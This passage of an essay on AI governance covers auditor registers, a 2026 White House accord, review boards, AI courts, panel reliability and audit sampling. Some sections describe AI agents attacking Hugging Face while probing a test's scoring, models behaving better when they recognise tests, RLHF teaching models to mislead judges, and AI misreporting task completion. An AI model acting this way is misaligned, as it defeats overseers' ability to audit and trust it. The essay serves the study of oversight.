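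AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or carry out audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or assigning anyone who had an important role in the audited activity at the company during the previous 12 months. People may not seek a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but lawmakers dropped that rule, so an auditor who wants a job there could write a favorable report and apply soon after the audit ends.

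The register will at least make auditors easier to find and report. Anyone can complain about an auditor, and the agency can remove one after giving it a chance to respond. But the law doesn't require the agency to verify what auditors say about themselves when they register. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and some customers will probably take it as a sign of quality, even though the state's website must say that the number isn't an endorsement. GAO's fictitious research board attracted a real customer with the words "HHS approved".

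Illinois and California both ban payments that depend on an audit's result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the developers they assess pay them. It cites minimum conditions for independent evaluation that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw. The state bans stop a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire a milder auditor the following year, as drug companies can do with independent research boards.

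### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

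The external auditor's task is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the accord's wording as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs its monitoring to catch 60% of a model's attempts to break into other systems, and the monitoring does so, the controls are operating as intended. The accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 60% is good enough.

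Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. They should be involved because they know their systems better than anyone, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can pass. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its promises into law later.

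The government has a separate voluntary scheme for examining models itself. In June Trump signed an executive order asking for access to advanced models a month before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. In September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. Unlike private auditors, government reviewers don't depend on fees from developers, but as long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what standard the reviewers apply or whether they apply it consistently.

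More federal policy may follow. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. In Congress, a bipartisan pair of legislators has released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper mentions as another proposal in which independent audits are being considered. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own if the federal standard required equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it has no rules on reporting incidents.

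### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to hosting embedded evaluators. These are people from outside organisations who work within the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see a decision while there was still time to change it. If managers shortened a safety test to meet a launch date, a yearly auditor might find out months later from the paperwork, or not at all. But an evaluator who works alongside the safety team every day may become reluctant to criticise it, much as members of animal research committees may be reluctant to criticise colleagues. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but they would know less about each company's systems.

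How well an outside evaluator can check a company depends on whether it can choose what to inspect and publish without the company's permission. An evaluator that sees only what managers offer and needs their approval to publish is closer to a consultant. Both pledges are voluntary, so the companies can narrow or withdraw them.

### The reviews of the Hugging Face attack

A review from August 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders can do. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published a report on the attack, and on the same day so did METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

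The reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR described its own investigation as independent and brief. It examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning but could hardly have done so without OpenAI's records, which limits what the reports' agreement can prove. An outside reviewer could have caught OpenAI miscounting the agents in its records, but if the records were incomplete, all the reports could share the same error, just as research boards can agree on a bad consent form.

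It didn't take an ethics panel to decide that the agents shouldn't have attacked another company, but their motive was harder to judge. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Christiano's definition of intent alignment requires a judgment about motive, and Großmann's objection that nobody can observe an intention directly applies to agents at least as much as to people. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it is an interpretation of records that another team could read differently.

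The investigation also shows why it matters who decides whether to hold a review. Under the Illinois act, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. An attack that injured nobody and did less than catastrophic damage would count as one only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could use this definition to argue that it didn't have to report a serious break-in.

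### Review boards for AI

Audits could show whether developers keep their promises, but someone still has to judge whether the promises are good enough. Several proposals would assign that judgment to a body modelled on a research ethics board, a hospital ethics committee or a court.

The most direct option is to use research ethics boards. *Governing AI-driven health research* examines the problems these boards face in universities and companies, and recommends adapting them rather than simply giving them more work. Boards in the United States would need some adaptation because the Common Rule has gaps. For example, a board could follow the rule perfectly and never ask what a hospital will do with an AI system after the study ends. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is the closest thing to an adapted board in operation, though nobody has shown that it prevents harm.

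In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier applied the idea to AI companies. One role they considered for such a board was reviewing each model before release, as a research board reviews a study, but for safety and ethics in general, not only for risks to research participants. The board could do the review itself, check the company's own review or pay for an outside one. They argued that its value would depend on whether it had the expertise and resources to do this and whether its decisions were binding.

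Schuett and colleagues also saw a danger in adding reviewers. If a company's engineers expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes, they may check their own work less carefully. Suppose the engineers miss 10% of serious flaws and a part-time board misses half of those that reach it. Together they would miss 5%. But if the engineers start missing 25% because they rely on the board, the combined figure would rise to 12.5%, which is worse than the 10% missed with no board. Schuett and colleagues think companies can reduce this danger by making clear what the board does and doesn't check.

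Companies have tried several kinds of review body. DeepMind's internal review committee had a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to Schuett and colleagues. Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leaders on AI. Meta's Oversight Board has binding power over individual posts, but not over AI models. After most of Axon's ethics board resigned, the company replaced it in late 2022 with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. These examples show that companies will listen to a review body and sometimes give it real influence, but they don't show that companies will let one block an important product against their wishes.

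### A veto over harmful uses

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, are concerned about the use of AI research for weapons and surveillance. They propose that universities and funders set up committees with the power to block the transfer or use of research, but not the research itself or its publication. A committee could act only for reasons fixed in advance, such as a credible military use or a breach of international law, and people could appeal its decisions. Communities likely to be harmed by the technology would help make these decisions, not just advise on them.

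They support the idea with a simple mathematical model. Part of it describes a chain of *n* people or organisations who each have some responsibility for how research ends up being used. The model divides responsibility equally and assumes that each further link in the chain coordinates with the others with probability *α*. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then:

enforceable share = *α*ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

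With the default values *α* = 0.95 and *n* = 6, this is 0.774 / 6, or about 13%. Everyone in the chain can say that someone else is responsible.

Another part describes competition. Each institution chooses how much restraint to show, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Restraint improves its reputation but costs money, and an institution that takes military work gains more when its competitors refuse it. If all institutions choose what is best for themselves, their restraint settles at:

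restraint = *γ* / (2*κ* + *β*)

Here *γ* is the benefit to reputation, *κ* is the cost of restraint and *β* is the gain from taking work that others refuse. With the default values *γ* = 0.3, *κ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.8, restraint is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15.

The model gives a reasonable account of why voluntary restraint might be weak. It can't show that a veto would work better, because that is one of its assumptions. When a committee has a veto, the model sets the enforceable share to 100% and restraint to whatever level the committee demands. A real committee might misjudge the risk, disagree with another university's committee or come under the influence of the people it regulates.

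Sahoo and colleagues argue that vetoes have proved effective elsewhere, and cite research ethics boards and nuclear inspections. Research ethics boards can veto studies, but nobody has measured how well this protects participants. Nuclear inspectors can visit sites and report what they find, but they can't shut down a country's weapons programme, so their role is closer to an audit than a veto. Giving affected communities a vote would include people the older institutions tend to leave out, but it wouldn't remove disagreement. For example, a system that detects incoming missiles may protect a town on one side of a border and help the army that is shelling a town on the other. Sahoo and colleagues accept that a hostile group could capture a veto committee, and they call for research on real veto decisions.

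### Courts and case law for AI

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses courts as a model instead. Some developers train their models to follow written principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In *Public Constitutional AI*, a 2024 article, Abiri argues that the public should help write such principles and that "AI courts" should decide how to apply them to particular cases. Developers would use the rulings as examples in training.

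An AI court's rulings would help clarify written principles. A rule that a model should respect people's autonomy doesn't settle whether the model should help a man plan a dangerous solo climb. After the court had ruled on that case and several like it, developers would have a better idea of what the rule meant, and critics could read the court's reasons. But a mistaken precedent could do more harm than one set by a local research board, because a developer might train it into a model that millions of people use. The court would need a quick way to hear appeals and get its corrections into later models.

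Abiri's courts are still a proposal, but developers have tried involving the public in writing the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This suggests that a company can use principles from the public without making its model less capable. The experiment doesn't show that the public's principles were better, and Anthropic still ran the process.

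Other researchers have tested legal methods on a small scale. In the 2025 paper *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Lucy He and colleagues studied how often interpreters disagree about what a written principle requires of a model. They tried rewriting ambiguous principles, as a legislature might amend an unclear law, and giving the interpreters rules for reading them, like those judges use for statutes. Both methods made verdicts more consistent across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. However, the interpreters were language models, which may share habits that a panel of people would not.

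In *Case Law Grounding*, a 2023 study, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang compared written rules with precedents in five groups that had to decide questions such as which online comments were unacceptable. In four of the five, people and AI models predicted the group's judgment significantly better when they could consult its past decisions than when they had a list of principles. This fits Stark's account of research boards, whose members also find it easier to follow an earlier case than to agree on a principle. But Chen and Zhang counted a decision as correct if it matched the group's own view. If a group had treated some people unfairly in the past, its precedents would help an AI model predict that unfairness more accurately.

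## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

The table compares the main institutions by the standard they apply, where they get their facts, how much power they have and who can correct them.

| Institution | Standard | Source of facts | Power | Measured agreement | Who pays or appoints | Route of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics boards | Written criteria with no formula for weighing them | The researcher's protocol | Binding in the US | Two English committees would agree 49–61% of the time on three studies | A university, hospital or drug company | A reply to the same board |
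| Hospital ethics committees | The patient's wishes and interests | The treating team and the family | Usually advisory | Individual consultants differed on paper cases | The hospital | Ignoring the advice, or going to court |
| Texas hospital committees | Listed factors, since 2023 | The treating team and the family | Binding after a deadline | Unmeasured | The hospital | Transfer to another hospital, or a limited court review |
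| Federal sentencing judges | Statutes and advisory guidelines | Both sides and a probation officer | Binding | In 1974, judges split over prison in 16 of 20 cases | The president and Senate, for life | Appeal |
| Immigration judges | A legal definition of who needs asylum | Mostly the applicant's own story | Binding | Two Miami judges granted asylum to 5% and 88% of Colombians | The attorney general | Appeal |
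| Constitutional courts | Rights in a few broad words | Both sides | Binding, even on legislatures | Split votes, such as 4–3 | Mostly politicians | Amendment, override or a later reversal |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's rules, read in light of human rights | Meta, the person appealing and experts | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Unmeasured | Meta funds it | A second panel, before publication |
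| AI auditors in Illinois | The act and the developer's own framework | The developer's records | Cannot stop a release | None until audits start in 2028 | The developer | The next yearly audit |

### Patterns and exceptions

Evaluators tend to agree more when their standard is specific. Pain was the only aspect of the animal protocols with detailed criteria, and the only one on which raters did not differ significantly. Federal judges' average sentences also moved closer together under binding guidelines. Asylum cases are the main exception, because immigration judges apply a legal definition but often disagree about whether to believe the applicant.

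Most of these bodies learn the facts from the people they judge. A research board reads the researcher's own protocol, and the Oversight Board depends on Meta for many of its facts. Courts are the exception, since each side can challenge the other's evidence. An AI auditor has no opposing side to point out gaps in the developer's records.

Evaluators can have binding power without being independent. Federal judges have both power and independence, but immigration judges and Texas hospital committees give binding verdicts while working for one side of the dispute or for that side's employer. None of these bodies had to show that its verdicts were accurate before it received its power. Requiring an evaluator of AI conduct to prove its accuracy first would therefore ask more of it than society asked of research boards or judges. That requirement may still be reasonable for a body whose mistakes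 could spread to millions of users.

People who want permission usually have more ways to correct a verdict than the people it might harm. An American researcher can answer a board's objections, and a drug company can try another board, but a participant cannot appeal against an approval. Ordinary courts and the Oversight Board are more even-handed. The Oversight Board heard an appeal from someone who wanted a faked video of a Scottish councillor removed. The Illinois audits follow the more common pattern, since only the state attorney general can enforce the act.

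### Agreement about AI conduct

Researchers have begun to measure how much people agree about AI systems' answers, and the results resemble those for the older institutions. In *DisaBench* (2026), people labelled AI answers as harmful or safe for disabled people. They disagreed about 143 of 525 answers (27%), and their average kappa was 0.31. Agreement was lowest for "pity" (0.09) and "erasure" (0.18) and highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

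*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences. Three people read the same 100 moral dilemmas, along with the likely consequences of each choice. They agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92). They agreed much less about which action was right (kappa 0.32 to 0.36), although each pair still gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from weighing one person's good against other considerations, as it did among the ethics consultants and the Canadian judges.

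*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found higher agreement when people rated the harmfulness of AI outputs on a scale. For GPT-4o, they gave exactly the same rating 79% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.94. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale, which lower this score only slightly. A yes-or-no label has no neighbouring points, so some of the gap between 0.31 and 0.94 probably comes from how researchers count disagreement.

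Evaluators can also seem less reliable than they are when violations are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam more than 97% of the time, but the rarity of scams lowered their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The same problem arose in *SpecEval* (2025) when people judged whether AI models had followed written rules, because most of the answers complied. A panel judging AI conduct would often face this problem, as research boards that approve nearly everything already do.

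### Does disagreement mean that nobody can judge?

A sceptic might conclude that nothing can evaluate values, because panels that could detect right and wrong would reach the same verdict, and panels often disagree.

Noise makes an evaluator less precise but not useless. Radiologists' readings of mammograms vary too, yet mammograms still provide information about cancer. A biopsy can later show which reading was right, but no such test exists for a verdict about values. Agreement therefore matters more for moral panels than for radiologists, because it is one of the few measurable signs of quality.

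The cases in which people measure disagreement may also be unusually hard. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that lawsuits that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, each side estimates how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal standard and makes some error. The two sides then go to trial only if:

*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

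Here *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and *P*_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. *C* is both sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the sum in dispute.

Suppose a patient sues a doctor for $100,000 and a trial would cost the two of them $20,000 more than settling. They go to trial only if the patient's estimate of the chance of winning exceeds the doctor's by more than 20 percentage points. If the doctor's care was close to the legal standard, a modest disagreement about the facts might lead the patient to put that chance at 50% and the doctor to put it at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the care was clearly adequate, the same disagreement might produce estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%. The gap is about two points, so they settle. Close cases therefore go to trial more often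 than clear ones.

Klerman and Lee's 2025 review, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, found strong support for the idea that tried cases differ from settled ones, but only modest support for Priest and Klein's more famous prediction that plaintiffs tend to win about half of trials. In one study, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Klerman and Lee's own study with Helland found little or no selection among cases in New York City. Selection is thus common but not universal, and it doesn't always favour the closest cases, since the parties in the malpractice study were more likely to settle claims with merit.

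*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the mix of easy and hard cases. It describes a statistical model, trained on American civil lawsuits, that forecast from each new document whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The model was right 61% of the time, while always guessing "settlement" would have been right 45% of the time. For about one document in 20, it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, and 95–97% of those forecasts were correct. Cases that lasted longer were harder to predict from the start, so uncertain cases made up a disproportionate share of those still in court after several years.

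Lera and colleagues also found that information about the judge and the law firms improved predictions little once the model had the facts and the results of similar cases. This is some evidence against large differences between judges in ordinary civil cases, though a judge's influence may already show in how lawyers argue the case or whether they settle. The study also forecast outcomes rather than comparing how two judges would decide the same case.

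Selecting hard cases can greatly lower measured agreement. Suppose two panels agree on 99% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. They agree on 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 94%, of all cases, but a researcher who gave them only hard cases would report 50%. Several of the low figures in the table come from unusually contentious cases, including the English herbal medicine trial and the disputes that supreme courts choose to hear.

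Selection can't explain all the disagreement, though. Judges in the 1974 sentencing experiment disagreed widely about files typical of the courts' work, and the animal research committees also disagreed widely about ordinary protocols that other committees had recently handled.

Most of what people ask AI systems to do is uncontroversial, so two panels would probably agree about nearly all of it. But a high average rate of agreement can hide disagreement over contested requests, such as one for help planning a dangerous climb. Panels are least reliable in those cases, which are also the ones where people most need a verdict.

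### How reliable are operators?

The argument for intent alignment depends on operators being able to tell whether an AI did what they wanted. If inconsistent verdicts disqualify panels from judging values, they should also disqualify operators from judging intentions, because the evidence suggests that operators are inconsistent too.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) studied the judgments of four open-source software maintainers, who have the authority to decide which changes their projects accept. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without being told which was which. Their projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them in this review.

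Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The maintainers reviewed old versions of the software without their usual automated checks, and a project's standards can change. Someone else may also have made the original decision, in which case the result measures disagreement within a project more than one person's inconsistency. The disagreements were often small. The maintainers thought about 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

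The AI-written code changes show how a test that is easy to run can miss what an operator wants. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed a standard set of automated tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some of the rejected changes had bugs, and others worked but were badly written. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, so newer ones that could respond to criticism might do better.

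*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether individuals agree with themselves. Ten people chose between pairs of AI answers and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, though the sample was small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one person scored the same answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 one time and 54 another. This example was chosen from cases already known to be inconsistent, so it doesn't show how often people change their minds this much.

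People can even fail to notice that they have been given the option they rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand them the rejected face, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time, and no more than 26% of the time by the most generous count. Some explained their choice by citing features found only in the face they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the trick with 50 people who were comparing AI answers. Each person had four choices secretly reversed, and 39 noticed none of the reversals.

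These experiments involved choices that mattered little to the people making them. Someone who sends an AI to buy apples will notice if it returns with oranges. But many of the tasks people now give AI systems produce long reports or thousands of lines of code, and an operator checking that work is more like the people comparing unfamiliar answers. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found that simulated users often thought a failed task was complete, sometimes because the AI had misrepresented what it had done. Real users might make this mistake more or less often.

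Operators still have one advantage over panels. They are entitled to decide what they want, so if they change their minds, the new answer may be right. A panel that gives two people different verdicts on the same conduct has treated at least one of them arbitrarily, unless it can give a reason for the difference. But the operator's advantage comes from having the authority to decide, and it doesn't make their judgment easier to check.

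Even if all panels and operators agreed, they could still be wrong. The specialists who saw no hope for Tinslee Lewis largely agreed, but she lived longer than they had forecast.

### What more panels can fix

The simplest remedy for noise is to ask more panels. As with judges' sentences, averaging reduces noise but not shared bias. With *m* independent panels, the expected squared error is:

bias² + noise² / *m*

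Suppose panels score the harm of an AI's conduct from 0 to 100, and their scores are on average 6 points too low, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The expected squared error of one panel's score is 36 + 81 = 117. Averaging the scores of three independent panels reduces it to 36 + 27 = 63, and averaging nine reduces it to 36 + 9 = 45. Adding more panels can't bring it below 36, because averaging doesn't remove the bias they share.

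When verdicts are yes or no, a majority vote serves the same purpose as averaging. If three independent panels are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right about 78% of the time.

| Each panel is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% | 92% |
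| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 25% |

The bottom row covers questions on which most panels make the same mistake, as American juries might have done about John Brown. Adding panels then makes the wrong verdict more likely and also makes it look more authoritative.

Real panels fall between full independence and copying one another. Suppose the same training leads the three panels in the top row to the same verdict in half of cases, and they decide independently in the other half. Each is still right 70% of the time in both halves. The majority is right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 78.4%, or about 74%, of cases, so the shared training removes half of the gain from using three panels instead of one.

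Choosing panellists with different experiences should reduce this problem. In *DisaBench*, each person rated harm highest in the categories closest to their own disability. Four people with the same disability might have agreed more often but overlooked more harms.

An institution can get the same result as a majority of three panels without convening all three for every case. It could ask two panels first and bring in a third only when they disagree. If each panel is right 70% of the time, the third has to meet in only 42% of cases.

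AI judges would be much cheaper still. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three AI models from different companies read the same written definitions and labelled conversations for harm. In every category tested, they were unanimous more often than three people were. When someone revises the definitions, an AI judge can read the new text at once, while people need retraining. *SpecEval* found that AI judges agreed with human raters at least as well as human raters agreed with one another.

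These results are evidence that AI judges are useful for applying rules that people have already settled. They are weaker evidence that AI judges should decide disputed questions, because the models may share a bias, as the interpreters in Lucy He's experiment may have. An AI judge may also be lenient towards conduct it would engage in itself, much as animal researchers may be towards one another. Human panels could check for this by judging a random sample of the same cases without seeing the AI judges' verdicts.

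### A billion interactions

Human panels are slow. According to Trace and Kolstoe, an English research ethics committee considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting, or one every 40 minutes. The committees meet once a month, so one of them would need more than 40 years to give 3,000 verdicts. Even if it worked full time, roughly 2,000 hours a year, it would need a year. Committees also have up to 18 members, so a single verdict can take 12 hours of people's time, not counting preparation.

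If an AI system had a billion interactions in a year, judging every one at the committee's pace would take about 333,000 full-time committees. At one minute per verdict, it would still take more than 8,000.

Auditing a random sample is more realistic, but a clean sample can't rule out rare violations. If a panel examines 3,000 randomly chosen interactions and finds no violations, it can say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, a sample of this size would still be clean about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A rate of 0.1% would mean a million violations in a billion interactions. To lower the limit to one in a million, the panel would need about three million clean interactions, which would take a thousand years of full-time work to review.

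This calculation assumes that the panel never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the true rate is 0.1%, and that the panel catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conduct. Among 3,000 interactions, it would catch about two of the three real violations and flag about 30 acceptable ones. The report would then list about 32 violations, nearly all of them false. A second independent panel could clear most of the false ones by reviewing just those 32, which would be a much better use of its time than reviewing 32 new interactions.

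Sampling works well for common, moderate harms, such as a model that flatters lonely users into spending money. It works poorly for rare catastrophes, because an act that happens once in a billion interactions will almost certainly not be in the sample. An institution would have to judge each such act before it happens, which is feasible if there are few of them. If one interaction in ten million involves something as serious as shutting down a hospital's computers, a billion interactions produce 100 such acts, and a committee could review them all in about 67 hours. The difficulty is recognising them in time. A person may also have to wait for an answer in an emergency, and delay does harm that nobody counts, as Whitney argues about medical research.

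Precedents, like those Abiri wants from AI courts, could let one verdict apply to many interactions. A precedent that applied to one interaction in 10,000 would govern 100,000 out of a billion. A wrong precedent would affect just as many, whereas a mistake in an audit affects only the estimate. Someone would also have to check that models apply the precedents to the right cases, which would again require sampling.

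These methods serve different purposes, and a sensible institution would probably use them together. It could require approval for a short list of irreversible acts, publish precedents on common questions, and sample ordinary interactions to check whether models follow those precedents. It should also hear complaints, because users can notice harms that a random sample misses. Handling complaints would probably be hard, judging by the Oversight Board, which decides only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives.

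### Models that recognise a test

A random sample of conduct is informative only if the rest of the conduct is similar. People sometimes behave better when they know they are being observed, so the undercover test of American research boards and the secret test of English ones are especially valuable. An AI model could also behave better in a test if a detail such as an implausible company name suggests that the situation is not real.

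METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand the test's scoring. If that is right, the agents treated the situation as a test and changed what they did because of it. That gives some reason to take seriously the concern that models act differently when they recognise a test, but it doesn't show whether these agents would have behaved better or worse in ordinary use, or how often other models recognise a test.

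An audit can be misleading if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model violates the rules in 1% of real interactions but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 99% of the time. Its violation rate in tests is then 0.01%. An auditor who ran 3,000 tests would have a 74% chance of seeing no violations, and would then conclude that the true rate was at most 0.1% when it was actually 1%.

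Auditors can avoid much of this problem by sampling records of real use afterwards, since nothing in those interactions indicates that they will be reviewed. But the records contain users' private conversations, and they may not include the rare dangerous situations that developers invent tests for.

A developer can also test a model in a way that no institution can test a doctor, by giving it the same situation thousands of times and changing one detail. An auditor could run 3,000 realistic cases with an obvious sign that they were tests and 3,000 without it. If the model broke the rules three times in the first group and 30 times in the second, the auditor would have good evidence that it behaves differently under observation. If the results were the same in both groups, the model might be consistent, or it might have recognised both as tests.

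### Systems trained on a panel's verdicts

Developers would probably want to use a panel's verdicts to train their models as well as to assess them. People also adapt to their judges, and a researcher whose consent form a board has rejected twice will write the third one with that board in mind. But training adjusts a model directly towards whatever the panel approved, over many thousands of examples, and the panel may approve conduct that doesn't deserve it.

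*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found this effect in a standard training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to prefer. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Although nobody intended the models to mislead anyone, training made them better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which the judges approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

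The experiment used older models, and its tasks had known right answers, so Wen and colleagues could tell that the judges had been fooled. A panel judging values would have no such answers to check against, so the same failure would be harder to detect. The panel's approval rate would rise, and everyone might think the model was becoming more ethical. An English committee spends 40 minutes on a study, much longer than Wen's judges had. Giving a panel more time would probably help, but it would also make the problem of scale worse.

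A more practical safeguard is to use separate verdicts for training and auditing. One panel could supply examples to the developer, while a second panel with different members audited the finished model and kept its cases secret. If the model's approval rate rose with the first panel but not the second, the model would probably have learned to produce what the first panel approves of.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from challenging the reasons behind a verdict. It also may not always work. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which AI companies compete for test scores and customers. Keeping test questions and their weights private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and real companies may respond differently. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the standard and the reasons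 for past verdicts but keep the next audit's cases secret, as teachers do with exams.

Even a secret audit loses its value if a developer can keep retaking it. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes small changes and tries 20 times, and each result is independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Drug companies can gain in the same way from trying several research boards, and a similar remedy would help here. The auditor should count and publish the failed attempts.
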